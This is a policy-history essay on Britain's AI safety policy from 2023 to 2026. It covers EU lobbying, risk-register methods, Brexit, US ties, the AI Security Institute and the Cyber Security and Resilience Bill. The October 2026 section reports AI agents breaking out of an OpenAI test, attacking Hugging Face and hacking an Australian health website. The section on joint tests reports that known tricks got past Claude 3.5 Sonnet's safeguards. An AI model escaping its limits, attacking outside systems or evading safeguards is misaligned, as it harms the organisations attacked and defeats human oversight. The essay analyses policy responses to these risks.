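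Mistral and Aleph Alpha had at least as much access to their governments as DeepMind had in London. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a co-founder and adviser who had been President Macron's digital minister until 2022. In office, O had said "we need more regulation". A year later he wrote that the proposed AI Act would in effect prohibit European language models. France's public ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues, but he sat on an official committee on generative AI. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, some of them with Chancellor Scholz. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the Act should cover applications but not models, and Corporate Europe Observatory says the German government took up this point.

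In November the French, German and Italian governments sent other EU members a joint paper on foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported on 19 November that they wanted codes of conduct with no penalties at first. Developers would publish model cards, short technical descriptions of their models. In a passage TechInformed quotes, the three governments wrote that the risks lay in how people applied AI "rather than in the technology itself". All three had signed the Bletchley Declaration less than three weeks earlier, agreeing that frontier models posed particular risks.

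The three governments' joint paper nearly derailed the AI Act. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, linked the paper to Aleph Alpha and to Mistral's ties with Macron, and quoted Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who refused to accept it. The December compromise gave the governments part of what they wanted. Developers of most general-purpose models faced only transparency rules, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the result "perfectly manageable". But developers of the most capable models still faced binding duties backed by fines, which the governments had tried to avoid.

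In November 2023 Sunak and his French, German and Italian counterparts all opposed early binding rules on large models, even though the companies closest to them said very different things about AI's dangers. Commercial pressure and hopes for growth help explain that shared resistance. The differences between the companies may help explain why leaders in Paris and Berlin did not take up the risk of extinction later in 2023, when the start-ups they most wanted to protect were warning them about regulation. Those differences cannot explain why the same leaders had not followed Sunak in raising it in May, because Mistral was then only weeks old and the Parliament had not yet adopted the draft that alarmed the company.

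## How did British security planning make room for AI catastrophe?

By 2023, British officials had been planning for rare disasters for nearly twenty years and had a standard method for doing so. The method suited AI misuse well but discrimination badly. This helps explain why the Taskforce chose to study cyberattacks and biological weapons, a choice that company interests do not explain. It also helps explain what ministers did about AI risk once they had taken it up, and why the subject survived two changes of prime minister. It does not explain why they took it up in May 2023, because the government added AI to its public list of national risks only that August.

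### How the National Risk Register works

The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment run by the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. For each risk, officials take four steps:

1. They write a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst version of the event that is still plausible.
2. They estimate the chance of it happening within a set period. In the 2023 edition this was five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for attacks.
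3. They score its impact, using measures such as deaths, economic cost and the loss of essential services.
4. They place it on a matrix of likelihood and impact, and a department takes charge of preparing for it. The health department, for example, owns pandemics.

Both scores run from 1 to 5, and each band covers much larger numbers than the one below.

| Score | Chance of happening | Deaths, one of the impact measures |
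|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

Suppose one event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, and another is certain to kill 100. The expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases, but on the matrix the first event scores 5 for deaths and the second scores 3. Planners score likelihood and impact separately because preparations such as vaccine stockpiles have to be made before an epidemic starts. A very unlikely disaster can therefore justify a good deal of preparation.

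A small group might use a very capable model to attack the electricity network in winter. Officials estimate the likelihood of a deliberate attack from the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. A model that writes working attack code raises the attackers' capability, so officials can increase the score of a risk they already track without deciding whether AI is itself a threat. The energy department would be responsible for the risk, and it already has plans for blackouts.

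Hiring software that marks women down does not fit this method. It might deny thousands of women an interview over several years, but the harm is already happening, so planners have no future event to prepare for. It kills nobody, and no department can rehearse an emergency response to it. Britain deals with such discrimination through equality law, so its absence from the register does not show that officials thought it unimportant. But a minister who asked the risk planners about the dangers of AI would have heard little about discrimination.

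Extinction also fits the method poorly. The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so an attack that killed 1,500 people would get the same score as the end of humanity. The method is best suited to catastrophes that resemble known ones, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance of losing control of an advanced AI system.

A high score does not guarantee good preparation either. Pandemic influenza was near the top of the register for years, yet the public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

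### AI enters the register

In December 2021 a House of Lords committee said in its report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* that government risk planners did not look far enough ahead, kept too much secret and paid too little attention to unlikely but very severe disasters. The Cabinet Office later extended the period over which it assessed accidents and natural hazards from two years to five, and disclosed much more in the 2023 risk register.

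That edition listed AI as a chronic risk instead of placing it on the matrix. Chronic risks are long-running problems, such as climate change, that wear down the economy, society or national security. Officials gave as examples more disinformation and, if Britain handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness, neither of which is a catastrophe. They also mentioned the AI safety summit, which Sunak had announced two months earlier, so the entry came after his change of policy and cannot have caused it.

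Risk planning had also influenced AI policy slightly earlier. In the March 2023 white paper, officials proposed a society-wide register of AI risks. That proposal is probably why the paper mentioned existential risk at all, since a list of risks by likelihood and impact needs a place for extreme ones.

A companion paper to the Government Office for Science's 2030 scenarios, also written for the Bletchley summit, covered generative AI up to 2025. It concluded that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. One would expect this conclusion from analysts who think in terms of intent, capability and vulnerability.

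### Security officials and the Taskforce

The three security officials on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board could bring this way of thinking directly into its work: the head of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The Taskforce wrote in its September 2023 report that several frontier risks "touch areas of national security". The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic, so he had seen the effects of an unlikely disaster first-hand.

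The Taskforce's choice of partners reflected the same concerns. Trail of Bits, an American security firm, was to study how frontier models might affect cyberattacks. ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests for catastrophic risks, had already examined whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The Taskforce also planned to work with researchers at RAND, an American institute with long experience of defence research.

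Security also gave ministers a good reason to test models themselves. A tester may need knowledge that governments keep secret to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon. Companies cannot easily hire people with that knowledge, and ministers would not want the results published. Testing for bias in hiring offers no comparable reason for secrecy, since outside researchers can do much of it with invented CVs.

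But the board dates from September, three months after Sunak announced the summit, so the documented security link explains the choice of tests better than it explains the decision to make AI safety a national cause. Intelligence officials may have warned Sunak privately before then, which would probably have left no public trace.

### France, Germany and the Netherlands

Several continental governments also planned for rare disasters, so such planning alone does not explain why Britain worried about AI catastrophe. Dutch analysts also score scenarios for likelihood and impact. In France, the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security coordinates crisis planning.

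Germany's civil protection office had been as willing as Britain's planners to consider extreme disasters. In 2012 it worked through a pandemic caused by an invented relative of the SARS virus. Its other scenarios up to 2019 included floods, a storm surge, a nuclear accident, drought and an earthquake, but none was about AI. In May 2023 Germany's cyber security agency published a paper on large language models, which dealt mostly with risks such as phishing, malicious code and unreliable answers.

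National risk assessments had no easy way to influence EU AI law. Since 2013, member states have had to send summaries of their assessments to the European Commission, but the purpose is cooperation on disasters. The officials who handle the summaries organise things like shared firefighting aircraft, while the Commission's digital department drafted the AI Act. Because the EU leaves national security to its members, nobody in Brussels was responsible for linking the assessments to the Act.

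France and Germany had tools similar to Britain's register, yet their leaders did not follow Sunak, which counts against the register as an explanation of why Britain differed. France did not put a national institute for AI evaluation under its defence and security secretariat until January 2025, more than a year after Britain founded AISI. The difference in 2023 was that a British prime minister had already decided to act.

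### From AI safety to AI security

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change. But the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

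The human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa objected that security is much narrower than safety. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, defines AI security as the protection of models, systems and infrastructure from outside threats and malicious people. AI safety also includes unintended harm to individuals and society. She found that the institute had changed the language of its public materials:

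- "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience".
- References to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" disappeared.
- A reference to public accountability gave way to one about keeping the public safe and secure.

She fears that a risk nobody studies will continue to look speculative, which lets officials keep ignoring it. In 2023, Hogarth and Sunak made much the same case for testing frontier models, and it applies equally to bias. The usual defence is that Britain already has equality and data protection regulators, while no other public body could test a model for help with weapons. That division of work is reasonable if those regulators have people who can examine a model.

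The institute's agenda still includes loss of control, which can happen without anyone acting maliciously. Rachovitsa therefore goes too far in claiming that the institute now deals only with security risks, at least as she defines them. The government cut back the institute's work closest to the rights framing and kept its work on catastrophe.

When the British and American governments suggested removing "safety" from the name of the international network of such institutes as well, the other members refused. The head of South Korea's institute said "safety risks don't suddenly disappear".

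### The October 2026 package

By autumn 2026 officials had real incidents to plan from. In July, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it emerged that an OpenAI model had also hacked an Australian government health website.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced a package of defences, only some of which was new action. The Cabinet Office, which keeps the risk register, published the package in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

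| Measure | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frontier models that search government systems for weaknesses | Two pilots had helped find and fix over 1,000; ministers promised to extend them |
| A response to major incidents involving AI agents | AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had begun work |
| Reporting of serious incidents and near misses | Under consideration |
| Ways to verify what developers claim about their models | Details to follow |

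Narayan also asked developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. No British law required them to hold it back.

*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after the Trump administration had blocked access for testers outside the United States. It also reports that a central monitoring service had cut the time government bodies took to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Twelve days later, ahead of the budget, ministers promised £120 million more for AISI and £100 million for a laboratory that would use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

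The near-miss proposal is a sensible answer to the main weakness of the 2023 scenarios. Airlines and nuclear operators study near misses because disasters are too rare to learn from alone. If companies report the times when an agent escapes its limits without doing harm, officials can estimate how often serious escapes are likely to happen and rely less on expert opinion.

Ministers' language had also changed. In 2023, officials justified their work by saying they could not rule out a disaster. According to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026), Narayan thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyberattack like Australia's.

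The government still discussed harm to individuals, but now mostly as crime. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament, began with deepfakes used to defraud people and "nudification" tools used to humiliate and blackmail them. In these cases the police can pursue an attacker, but when biased software rejects a job applicant, there is usually only an employer who bought a bad product.

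### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers chose to put their AI measures into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which they had designed for another purpose. The bill, introduced in November 2025, updates the 2018 rules that protect the networks behind essential services. It would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that the authorities designate as critical (Shelby, 2026, *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*). It would also cover companies that control large flows of electricity to smart appliances, according to the Westminster Brief record of a Lords debate. These organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller account within 72.

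Backbenchers had tried to use the Bill against AI catastrophe before the government did. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported it, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko sought statutory powers for AISI, as Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports. Such powers could have ended the institute's reliance on the companies' goodwill, depending on how Parliament drafted them.

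The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October, with the stated aim of letting ministers understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Regulations would follow after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Commentators disagree about how much power the clause gives ministers. In *Cyber security*, Miller reads the clause as letting them gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Under his reading, companies would not have to report near misses. He thinks this is too weak, because a company that never monitored its agents has no oversight to lose. Miller's firm works on AI security, so he has a commercial interest in stricter monitoring, but his objection is good.

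Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much stronger clause. She writes that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refused. A foreign developer could fall under the Bill as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. She also objects that the government introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left little time for scrutiny.

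The two readings may differ partly because the government left much to later regulations. Ministers could write narrow rules about information after an incident, or reach further by designating critical suppliers. They did little to settle the matter in the Commons. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

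Smith also warns that regulation could delay British access to new models. She cites research by GovAI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The British delays happened before this clause existed, so it did not cause them, but companies might hold back more models if they expected inspections. That would hurt the cyber defenders the Bill is meant to help.

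Even on the narrower reading, the amendment goes further than Sunak's ministers did, as they had dropped the idea of compulsory reporting for large models. Their successors revived the idea of a legal power after AI agents had attacked real organisations, and tied it to protecting services such as hospitals and power supplies. This let them avoid a general AI bill, in which MPs could have raised hiring, credit and policing.

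The Bill was not yet law at the end of November, when Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, called for humans to keep control of AI (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). MPs had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

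## What did Britain gain from frontier safety after Brexit?

Risk planning helps explain how officials handled AI once ministers had decided to act. It doesn't explain Sunak's bid for international leadership, since a government can prepare for disasters without inviting other countries to discuss them. Brexit may explain that bid, because Britain had less influence over other countries' rules outside the EU, and frontier safety offered it a leading role that required neither a large market nor a new law. But Brexit is a weaker explanation for why Sunak chose severe harm from advanced models as his subject.

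### Less influence over the rules

Britain left the EU in January 2020, more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so British ministers never had a vote on it. As a member, it would have had one of the largest votes among the national governments. The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, instead promised to work with partners to "shape approaches to AI governance under development", and gave the draft AI Act as an example.

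British companies could not ignore the Act either. *The United Kingdom and artificial intelligence* (Szczepański, 2024), written for members of the European Parliament, explains that the Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output that has an effect there. Roberts and colleagues expected the Act to influence British practice well beyond those companies, through the "Brussels Effect". A company that has to meet strict rules in a large market often follows them everywhere, because running two versions of a product costs more. It then presses other governments to adopt similar rules so that its rivals face the same costs.

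Britain's market is too small for this to work in reverse. Roberts and colleagues considered Britain a pioneer in AI assurance, which includes independent audits of AI systems, but doubted that British demand alone could sustain an industry of outside auditors. They also noted that Britain had no seat on the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, where officials were developing joint ways to measure AI risk. If the EU and the US agreed on rules, companies in Britain might follow them instead, making the lighter British rules irrelevant for several kinds of AI.

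EU law might apply within the United Kingdom. Northern Ireland still follows many EU product rules so that goods can cross the Irish border without checks, and the AI Act often treats AI as a product. Roberts and colleagues raised the possibility that an AI system could be legal in England but not in Northern Ireland. According to Szczepański, a House of Commons committee concluded in 2023 that the effect on British policy was unclear.

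Britain could still influence other regulators despite its smaller market. In 2015 its financial regulator launched a "regulatory sandbox", where companies test new products under its supervision. Regulators around the world copied the idea, and the Commission included it in the draft AI Act. Other governments will adopt a British idea if it is useful and easy to copy, but Britain cannot make them do so by threatening to close its market.

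### Leadership without a law

Ministers had presented leaving the EU as a chance both to regulate less and to lead. In July 2021 Oliver Dowden, then in charge of digital policy, wrote of "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation" (quoted by Ritchie and colleagues). Two months later, the National AI Strategy promised a "pro-innovation approach" and also referred to Britain having left the EU. In her foreword to the March 2023 white paper, Michelle Donelan wrote that Britain was now "free" to choose rules that would make it an AI superpower. The white paper also set the aim of leading the international conversation on AI governance.

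It was hard for Britain to get other countries to follow its rules when it had promised to have few. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, doubted that other countries would want the British model.

Frontier safety made this conflict easier to manage. Ministers could pay for tests, host other governments and support a scientific panel without passing a law. None of this broke their promise to business, conflicted with EU product rules or endangered the agreement that lets personal data flow from the EU. Sunak's "geographical home" for AI safety regulation was a place to discuss rules, and he proposed none of his own.

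The EU had also left much of frontier risk unaddressed. That began to change in the month Sunak announced his summit, when the European Parliament voted for duties on general-purpose models. But the EU was still known for rights and product safety, so Britain could take up frontier risk without seeming to follow the EU.

Britain also had some claim to the role. According to the 2021 strategy, British firms developing or adopting AI raised £1.78 billion in 2020, compared with £525 million in France and £386 million in Germany. Britain had DeepMind and a group of specialists in extreme risks, so it could offer expertise even though it could not impose rules.

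### The summit the Lords proposed in 2018

The idea of a British AI summit predates Britain's departure from the EU. In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on AI recommended that the government hold one in London by the end of 2019. Governments, companies, academics and civil society would attend "on as equal a footing as possible" and agree on a common framework for developing and using AI ethically.

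The Lords committee wanted Britain to lead on AI ethics. In the UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), the committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, said Britain could lead the international community in the ethical development of AI. The People Space, a website about work, quotes the committee's hope that Britain would find "a distinctive role for itself as a pioneer in ethical AI". The committee also wanted to steer countries towards cooperation and away from an AI arms race.

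This partly weakens any explanation that relies on Brexit alone. The referendum had taken place almost two years earlier, and Theresa May's government was already looking for industries in which Britain could lead after leaving. But the committee's main argument was about size. Britain attracted far less AI investment than the United States or China, so it needed a realistic role that suited its strengths. That would have been just as true if Britain had voted to remain. A medium-sized country can also want to host an AI summit without leaving the EU, as France did when it hosted one of Bletchley's successors in Paris in February 2025, as a member state with a full vote on the AI Act.

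In its June 2018 reply, the UK government listed the new bodies it was setting up and a deal with industry worth up to £950 million. It said these would help Britain show global leadership, but did not respond to the proposal for a summit. The committee also thought ethical leadership required Britain to change its military definition of an autonomous system. It had complained that the definition was out of step with most other governments', which made it harder for Britain to lead the debate on autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence replied that it had no plans to change the definition.

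The Lords had recommended a summit on ethics that gave civil society an equal footing, but Sunak held one on frontier safety and did not give civil society that footing. Britain wanted to lead on AI about as much in 2018 as in 2023, but in 2018 this was not enough to persuade ministers to hold a summit on any subject.

### Judgements of Britain's bid

Roberts and colleagues, writing shortly before Sunak announced the summit, inferred from government documents that ministers hoped leadership would attract AI companies and bring other countries closer to British values. They advised Britain to pursue these aims by presenting itself as an agile regulator, developing sandboxes and standards for auditing AI, and repairing its relations with the EU. They also thought Britain could strengthen its claim to lead by explaining how existing law applied to general-purpose models.

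Their advice was close to the subject Sunak chose, but they wanted regulators to protect people from the risks of these models and did not propose a summit or a testing institute. Two of the six worked at the Alan Turing Institute, which the government helped to found. These specialists were studying Britain's position after Brexit and did not recommend a campaign on frontier safety, so that position alone probably did not make the choice obvious.

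Gill gave a more favourable verdict straight after the summit in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank. He wrote that two weeks earlier, the agreements on testing, a scientific report and further summits would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. But he thought other governments had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's hopes of leadership, and might not do so again. He also doubted voters would notice.

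Gill expected British influence to decline because other countries would host the next summits and voluntary testing could soon become a legal requirement in the United States and Europe. He wrote that a post-Brexit government would naturally want to offer a flexible alternative to "a rules-bound EU", but that this alternative would carry less weight from outside the bloc. He was right about Europe, where the final AI Act made testing a legal requirement.

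The decline was not immediate. Britain co-chaired the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu AI promised to adopt safety frameworks for their frontier models. The United States had announced its own safety institute in the same week as the Bletchley summit, and other governments later founded similar bodies. This partly answers Sanchez-Graells's doubt, because several countries wanted a public body that could test models, even though other countries showed little interest in the white paper's approach to regulation.

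In Brussels, Szczepański recorded the argument that a search for new sources of growth after Brexit had revived British interest in AI, as well as the opposite concern that Brexit had made British leadership less likely. By February 2024 relations were improving. Britain had rejoined Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and Britain's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, offered to work with the EU on regulation. The government would have had less reason to make that offer if it mainly wanted to set itself apart from Brussels, although British companies needed access to the EU market in any case.

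### Why not another subject?

Brexit gave ministers a reason to look for a distinct role, but several subjects could have provided one.

| Subject | What Britain could offer in 2023 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter regulation | The white paper's principles and its experience with sandboxes | Gave other governments little to agree on |
| AI ethics | A data ethics centre and a standard for disclosing public bodies' algorithms | Several international bodies already worked on it |
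| Auditing and technical standards | Senior roles in international standards work; strong legal and professional firms | Too technical to attract many national leaders |
| Frontier safety | DeepMind, specialist researchers and £100 million | Little evidence about the worst risks; testing depended on the companies |

The strongest argument for the positioning explanation is that AI ethics had become a crowded field. A summit on ethical AI would have been new in 2018, but by 2021 the OECD, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI were all working on related questions, and Britain was involved in all four. A prime minister who wanted to be first would have had some reason to choose another subject.

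But Britain still had something new to offer on ethics. The UK government said in its 2021 strategy that no other country had yet developed a national standard for algorithmic transparency. Sunak could have invited governments to adopt one voluntarily, without new laws. A standard would have helped people find out when a public body used software to make decisions about them.

The 2021 strategy is also a useful test of the Brexit explanation, because officials discussed both Brexit and extreme AI risk in it. They wrote about the opportunities of leaving the EU and their ambition to lead the world in AI governance. A few pages later, they said they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" (very capable AI whose goals differ from those people intend). But they did not connect the two subjects. They planned to seek international influence through technical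 standards, human rights and the rule of law, and left catastrophic risk for security officials and researchers to study. Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021), in *Innovation and opportunity*, thought the strategy could be read primarily as a "signalling" document. Yet officials did not use extreme risk to set Britain apart from the EU, even in a text meant to show the world what the country stood for.

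Brexit may have made Britain's turn to frontier safety possible but did not trigger it. By 2021 Britain had left the EU, ministers wanted to lead on AI, and officials knew about the risk, yet the turn came only in 2023. Other countries outside the EU did not necessarily choose frontier safety either. Canada, a medium-sized country with some of the world's best-known AI researchers, introduced a general AI bill.

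### What would show that officials chose it for this reason

The government justified the summit's narrow scope by saying that existing forums had neglected frontier AI, which suggests that ministers wanted a subject nobody else had taken. But Britain would have found the same gap had it stayed in the EU, because the government was comparing the summit with bodies such as the G7 and the OECD, and Britain belonged to both.

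Ministers had also linked leadership to safety before Sunak met the three chief executives in May. When they announced the £100 million for the taskforce that spring, they wanted Britain to become "a global standard bearer for AI safety". At the time, they mostly used "safety" to mean reliable models that businesses and public services could use with confidence. This suggests that they wanted to lead on safety before they extended the term to existential threats. It does not show that they made the change because of the EU.

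Better evidence that Britain chose frontier safety for the sake of its status would be an options paper from April to June 2023 in which officials compared possible subjects and recommended this one because the EU had not claimed it. An earlier plan for a summit on growth or ethics would also support that explanation, especially if it showed that officials wanted to host a summit before they chose its subject. A record of Sunak deciding to act on the companies' warnings before anyone had thought about Britain's status would be evidence against it. Government files normally stay closed for 20 years, so historians may have to wait until 2043 to settle the question.

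Dunn's account of how Henry de Zoete brought the companies' warnings to Downing Street gives some support to the second possibility. De Zoete had worked on the campaign to leave the EU, but that is weak evidence of his motives in 2023, just as a researcher's past grants are weak evidence of theirs.

Sunak's successors kept AISI and promised it more money, which also counts against a purely tactical motive. If ministers had wanted frontier safety only because the EU had not claimed it, they should have lost interest once the AI Act covered the most capable models in 2024. The new ministers may have kept AISI because they took the danger seriously, or because an institute with staff and a budget is hard to close.

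## How closely did Britain follow the United States?

American influence explains why Britain did not pass some AI laws better than it explains why Britain emphasised frontier risk. After Britain left the EU, the United States was still its closest ally, and most frontier models came from American companies. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration turned against AI safety as a cause. British ministers talked more about growth that year and put off a promised AI law. But they kept funding model tests, and by late 2026 a British prime minister was warning that people might lose control of the technology, while Trump ridiculed such fears.

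### Before and at Bletchley

The American example probably helped put AI on Sunak's agenda. American officials heard the companies' warnings first, and de Zoete then arranged the same briefing for London. On 4 May 2023 Vice-President Harris met the heads of four technology companies at the White House. Sunak held his own meeting in Downing Street 20 days later, and he announced his summit in June, during a visit to Washington.

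Both governments then relied on promises from AI companies. Three developers promised Sunak early access to their models. A month later, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that outside experts would test their systems before release. Sunak announced a British safety institute on 26 October, and Harris announced an American one on 1 November. The announcements were too close together for either government to have copied the other's finished plan.

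Britain and the United States differed on whether to require AI developers to report to the government. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report their most powerful models. CSIS notes that the order set a lower computing threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, because officials were particularly worried about biological weapons. British ministers had dropped their own idea of a reporting rule. If Britain had been following Washington, it could easily have copied the American rule, since the same companies were about to send much the same information to American officials.

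The two governments also stressed different harms. In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and people's right to have a human reconsider an automated decision. Harris's speech in London a year later, about the old man who loses his health cover, raised similar concerns. CSIS describes the speech as a diplomatic version of what many critics of the summit were saying. Biden's officials worried about catastrophe as well, as the biological threshold shows, but they gave discrimination and consumer harm more prominence than Sunak did. Sunak took more of his framing from American companies than from the American government, whose priorities would probably have led him to hold a broader summit.

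### The 2024 agreement and the joint tests

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, the British science and technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, signed a legally non-binding memorandum on testing advanced models. The two institutes were to develop a common approach to testing, share information about models' capabilities and risks, consider exchanging staff, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

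The British and American AI safety institutes published the results of three joint exercises before the end of 2024. In November they reported on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's model. Before its release, they had tested whether it could help with biological research, cyberattacks and software development, and whether its safeguards held. Publicly known tricks got round the safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts. The same month, they and Singapore's institute reported on a trial of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1, run partly to find out whether different teams could get comparable results. In December they reported on OpenAI's o1. It performed about as well as the models they compared it with, except that it solved some cyberattack exercises involving cryptography that the others had not.

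The two institutes cooperated because they had similar aims, and Britain was at least an equal partner. AISI had more money than its American counterpart and had begun hiring earlier. The partnership also outlasted the Biden administration, which had signed it. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and in June 2025 his officials renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that the two institutes were still looking for weaknesses in the companies' safeguards.

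### Two refusals in Paris

France hosted the third summit in the Bletchley series in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. President Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the first executive director of Cambridge's existential risk centre, attended and described the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He reported that speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction from the opening address onwards, and that companies and researchers hastily booked rooms in hotels to present their safety work. He also found discussion of present harms "notably muted", so France had mostly replaced both the frontier-risk framing and the rights framing with investment.

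About 60 countries and organisations signed the final declaration, including France, Germany, China, India and the EU. Britain and the United States did not.

The British government said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. The closest thing to an official American explanation is the speech by Vice-President J. D. Vance, who told delegates he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked countries that wanted burdensome rules. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports wide speculation that the Americans also disliked the declaration's language on diversity and inclusion. He cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had insisted the declaration not mention existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations.

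On these accounts, the two governments had nearly opposite complaints. Britain thought the declaration contained too little about dangers to national security, while the United States had worked to keep the gravest danger out of it. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet suggested that Britain's refusal to sign could be a sign that it was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. They hoped that Britain and the EU might form an "AI risk management bloc".

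The rival interpretation is that Britain declined to sign the declaration to please the United States and looked for a respectable reason afterwards. Starmer's government wanted to avoid American tariffs, and AISI needed the goodwill of American companies. Joining China in signing a text that Vance had rejected might have annoyed the new president for little gain, since the declaration was not binding. Three days after Britain declined to sign, Peter Kyle dropped "safety" from the institute's name, which was in line with the Trump administration's views.

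Downing Street denied that it had followed the American lead. It would have said so whether or not it had, but two other facts support the denial. First, British officials signed separate statements on sustainability and cyber security at the same summit, and if *The Times* was right, sustainability was one of the subjects the Americans wanted to avoid. Second, Kyle continued to talk about extreme risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes him as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

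It is still hard to tell why Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, because objections to the text and a wish to accommodate Washington would both have led it to refuse, and it could have had both motives. The case for accommodation would be stronger if officials had been ready to sign until they learned of the American position, but no published record shows this. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that Britain gave up its framing to please Trump, though it does show that ministers were comfortable joining the United States in a position that France and Germany did not share.

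### The Tech Prosperity Deal

The two governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal, a memorandum of understanding with no legal force, during Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) lists its contents as cooperation on nuclear energy and quantum technology, joint AI research, exports of data centres and AI models, and closer alignment of AI policy and standards. American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure.

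The deal included AI safety work of a kind. The two institutes would continue their partnership, focusing on measuring what advanced models can do and on setting standards. Trump's officials were willing to support model testing as long as it served security and American industry, so Britain did not have to choose between AISI and the deal.

By December the American side had suspended it over trade disputes about online safety regulation, the digital services tax and British rules on American farm products. Talks restarted in February 2026, but Kirkwood reports that the two sides remained stuck on the tax and online safety. OpenAI had meanwhile withdrawn from part of the promised investment.

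The digital services tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. A company pays only if it earns more than £500 million worldwide from these services, and more than £25 million of that in Britain, so most of the companies affected are American. In August 2026 the Trump administration repeated a threat of 100 per cent tariffs and said it was "not a bluff", according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026). Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, signalled that he would discuss the tax. His officials held that an international arrangement could eventually replace it. Starmer had come close to cutting the tax in return for lower tariffs, but kept it.

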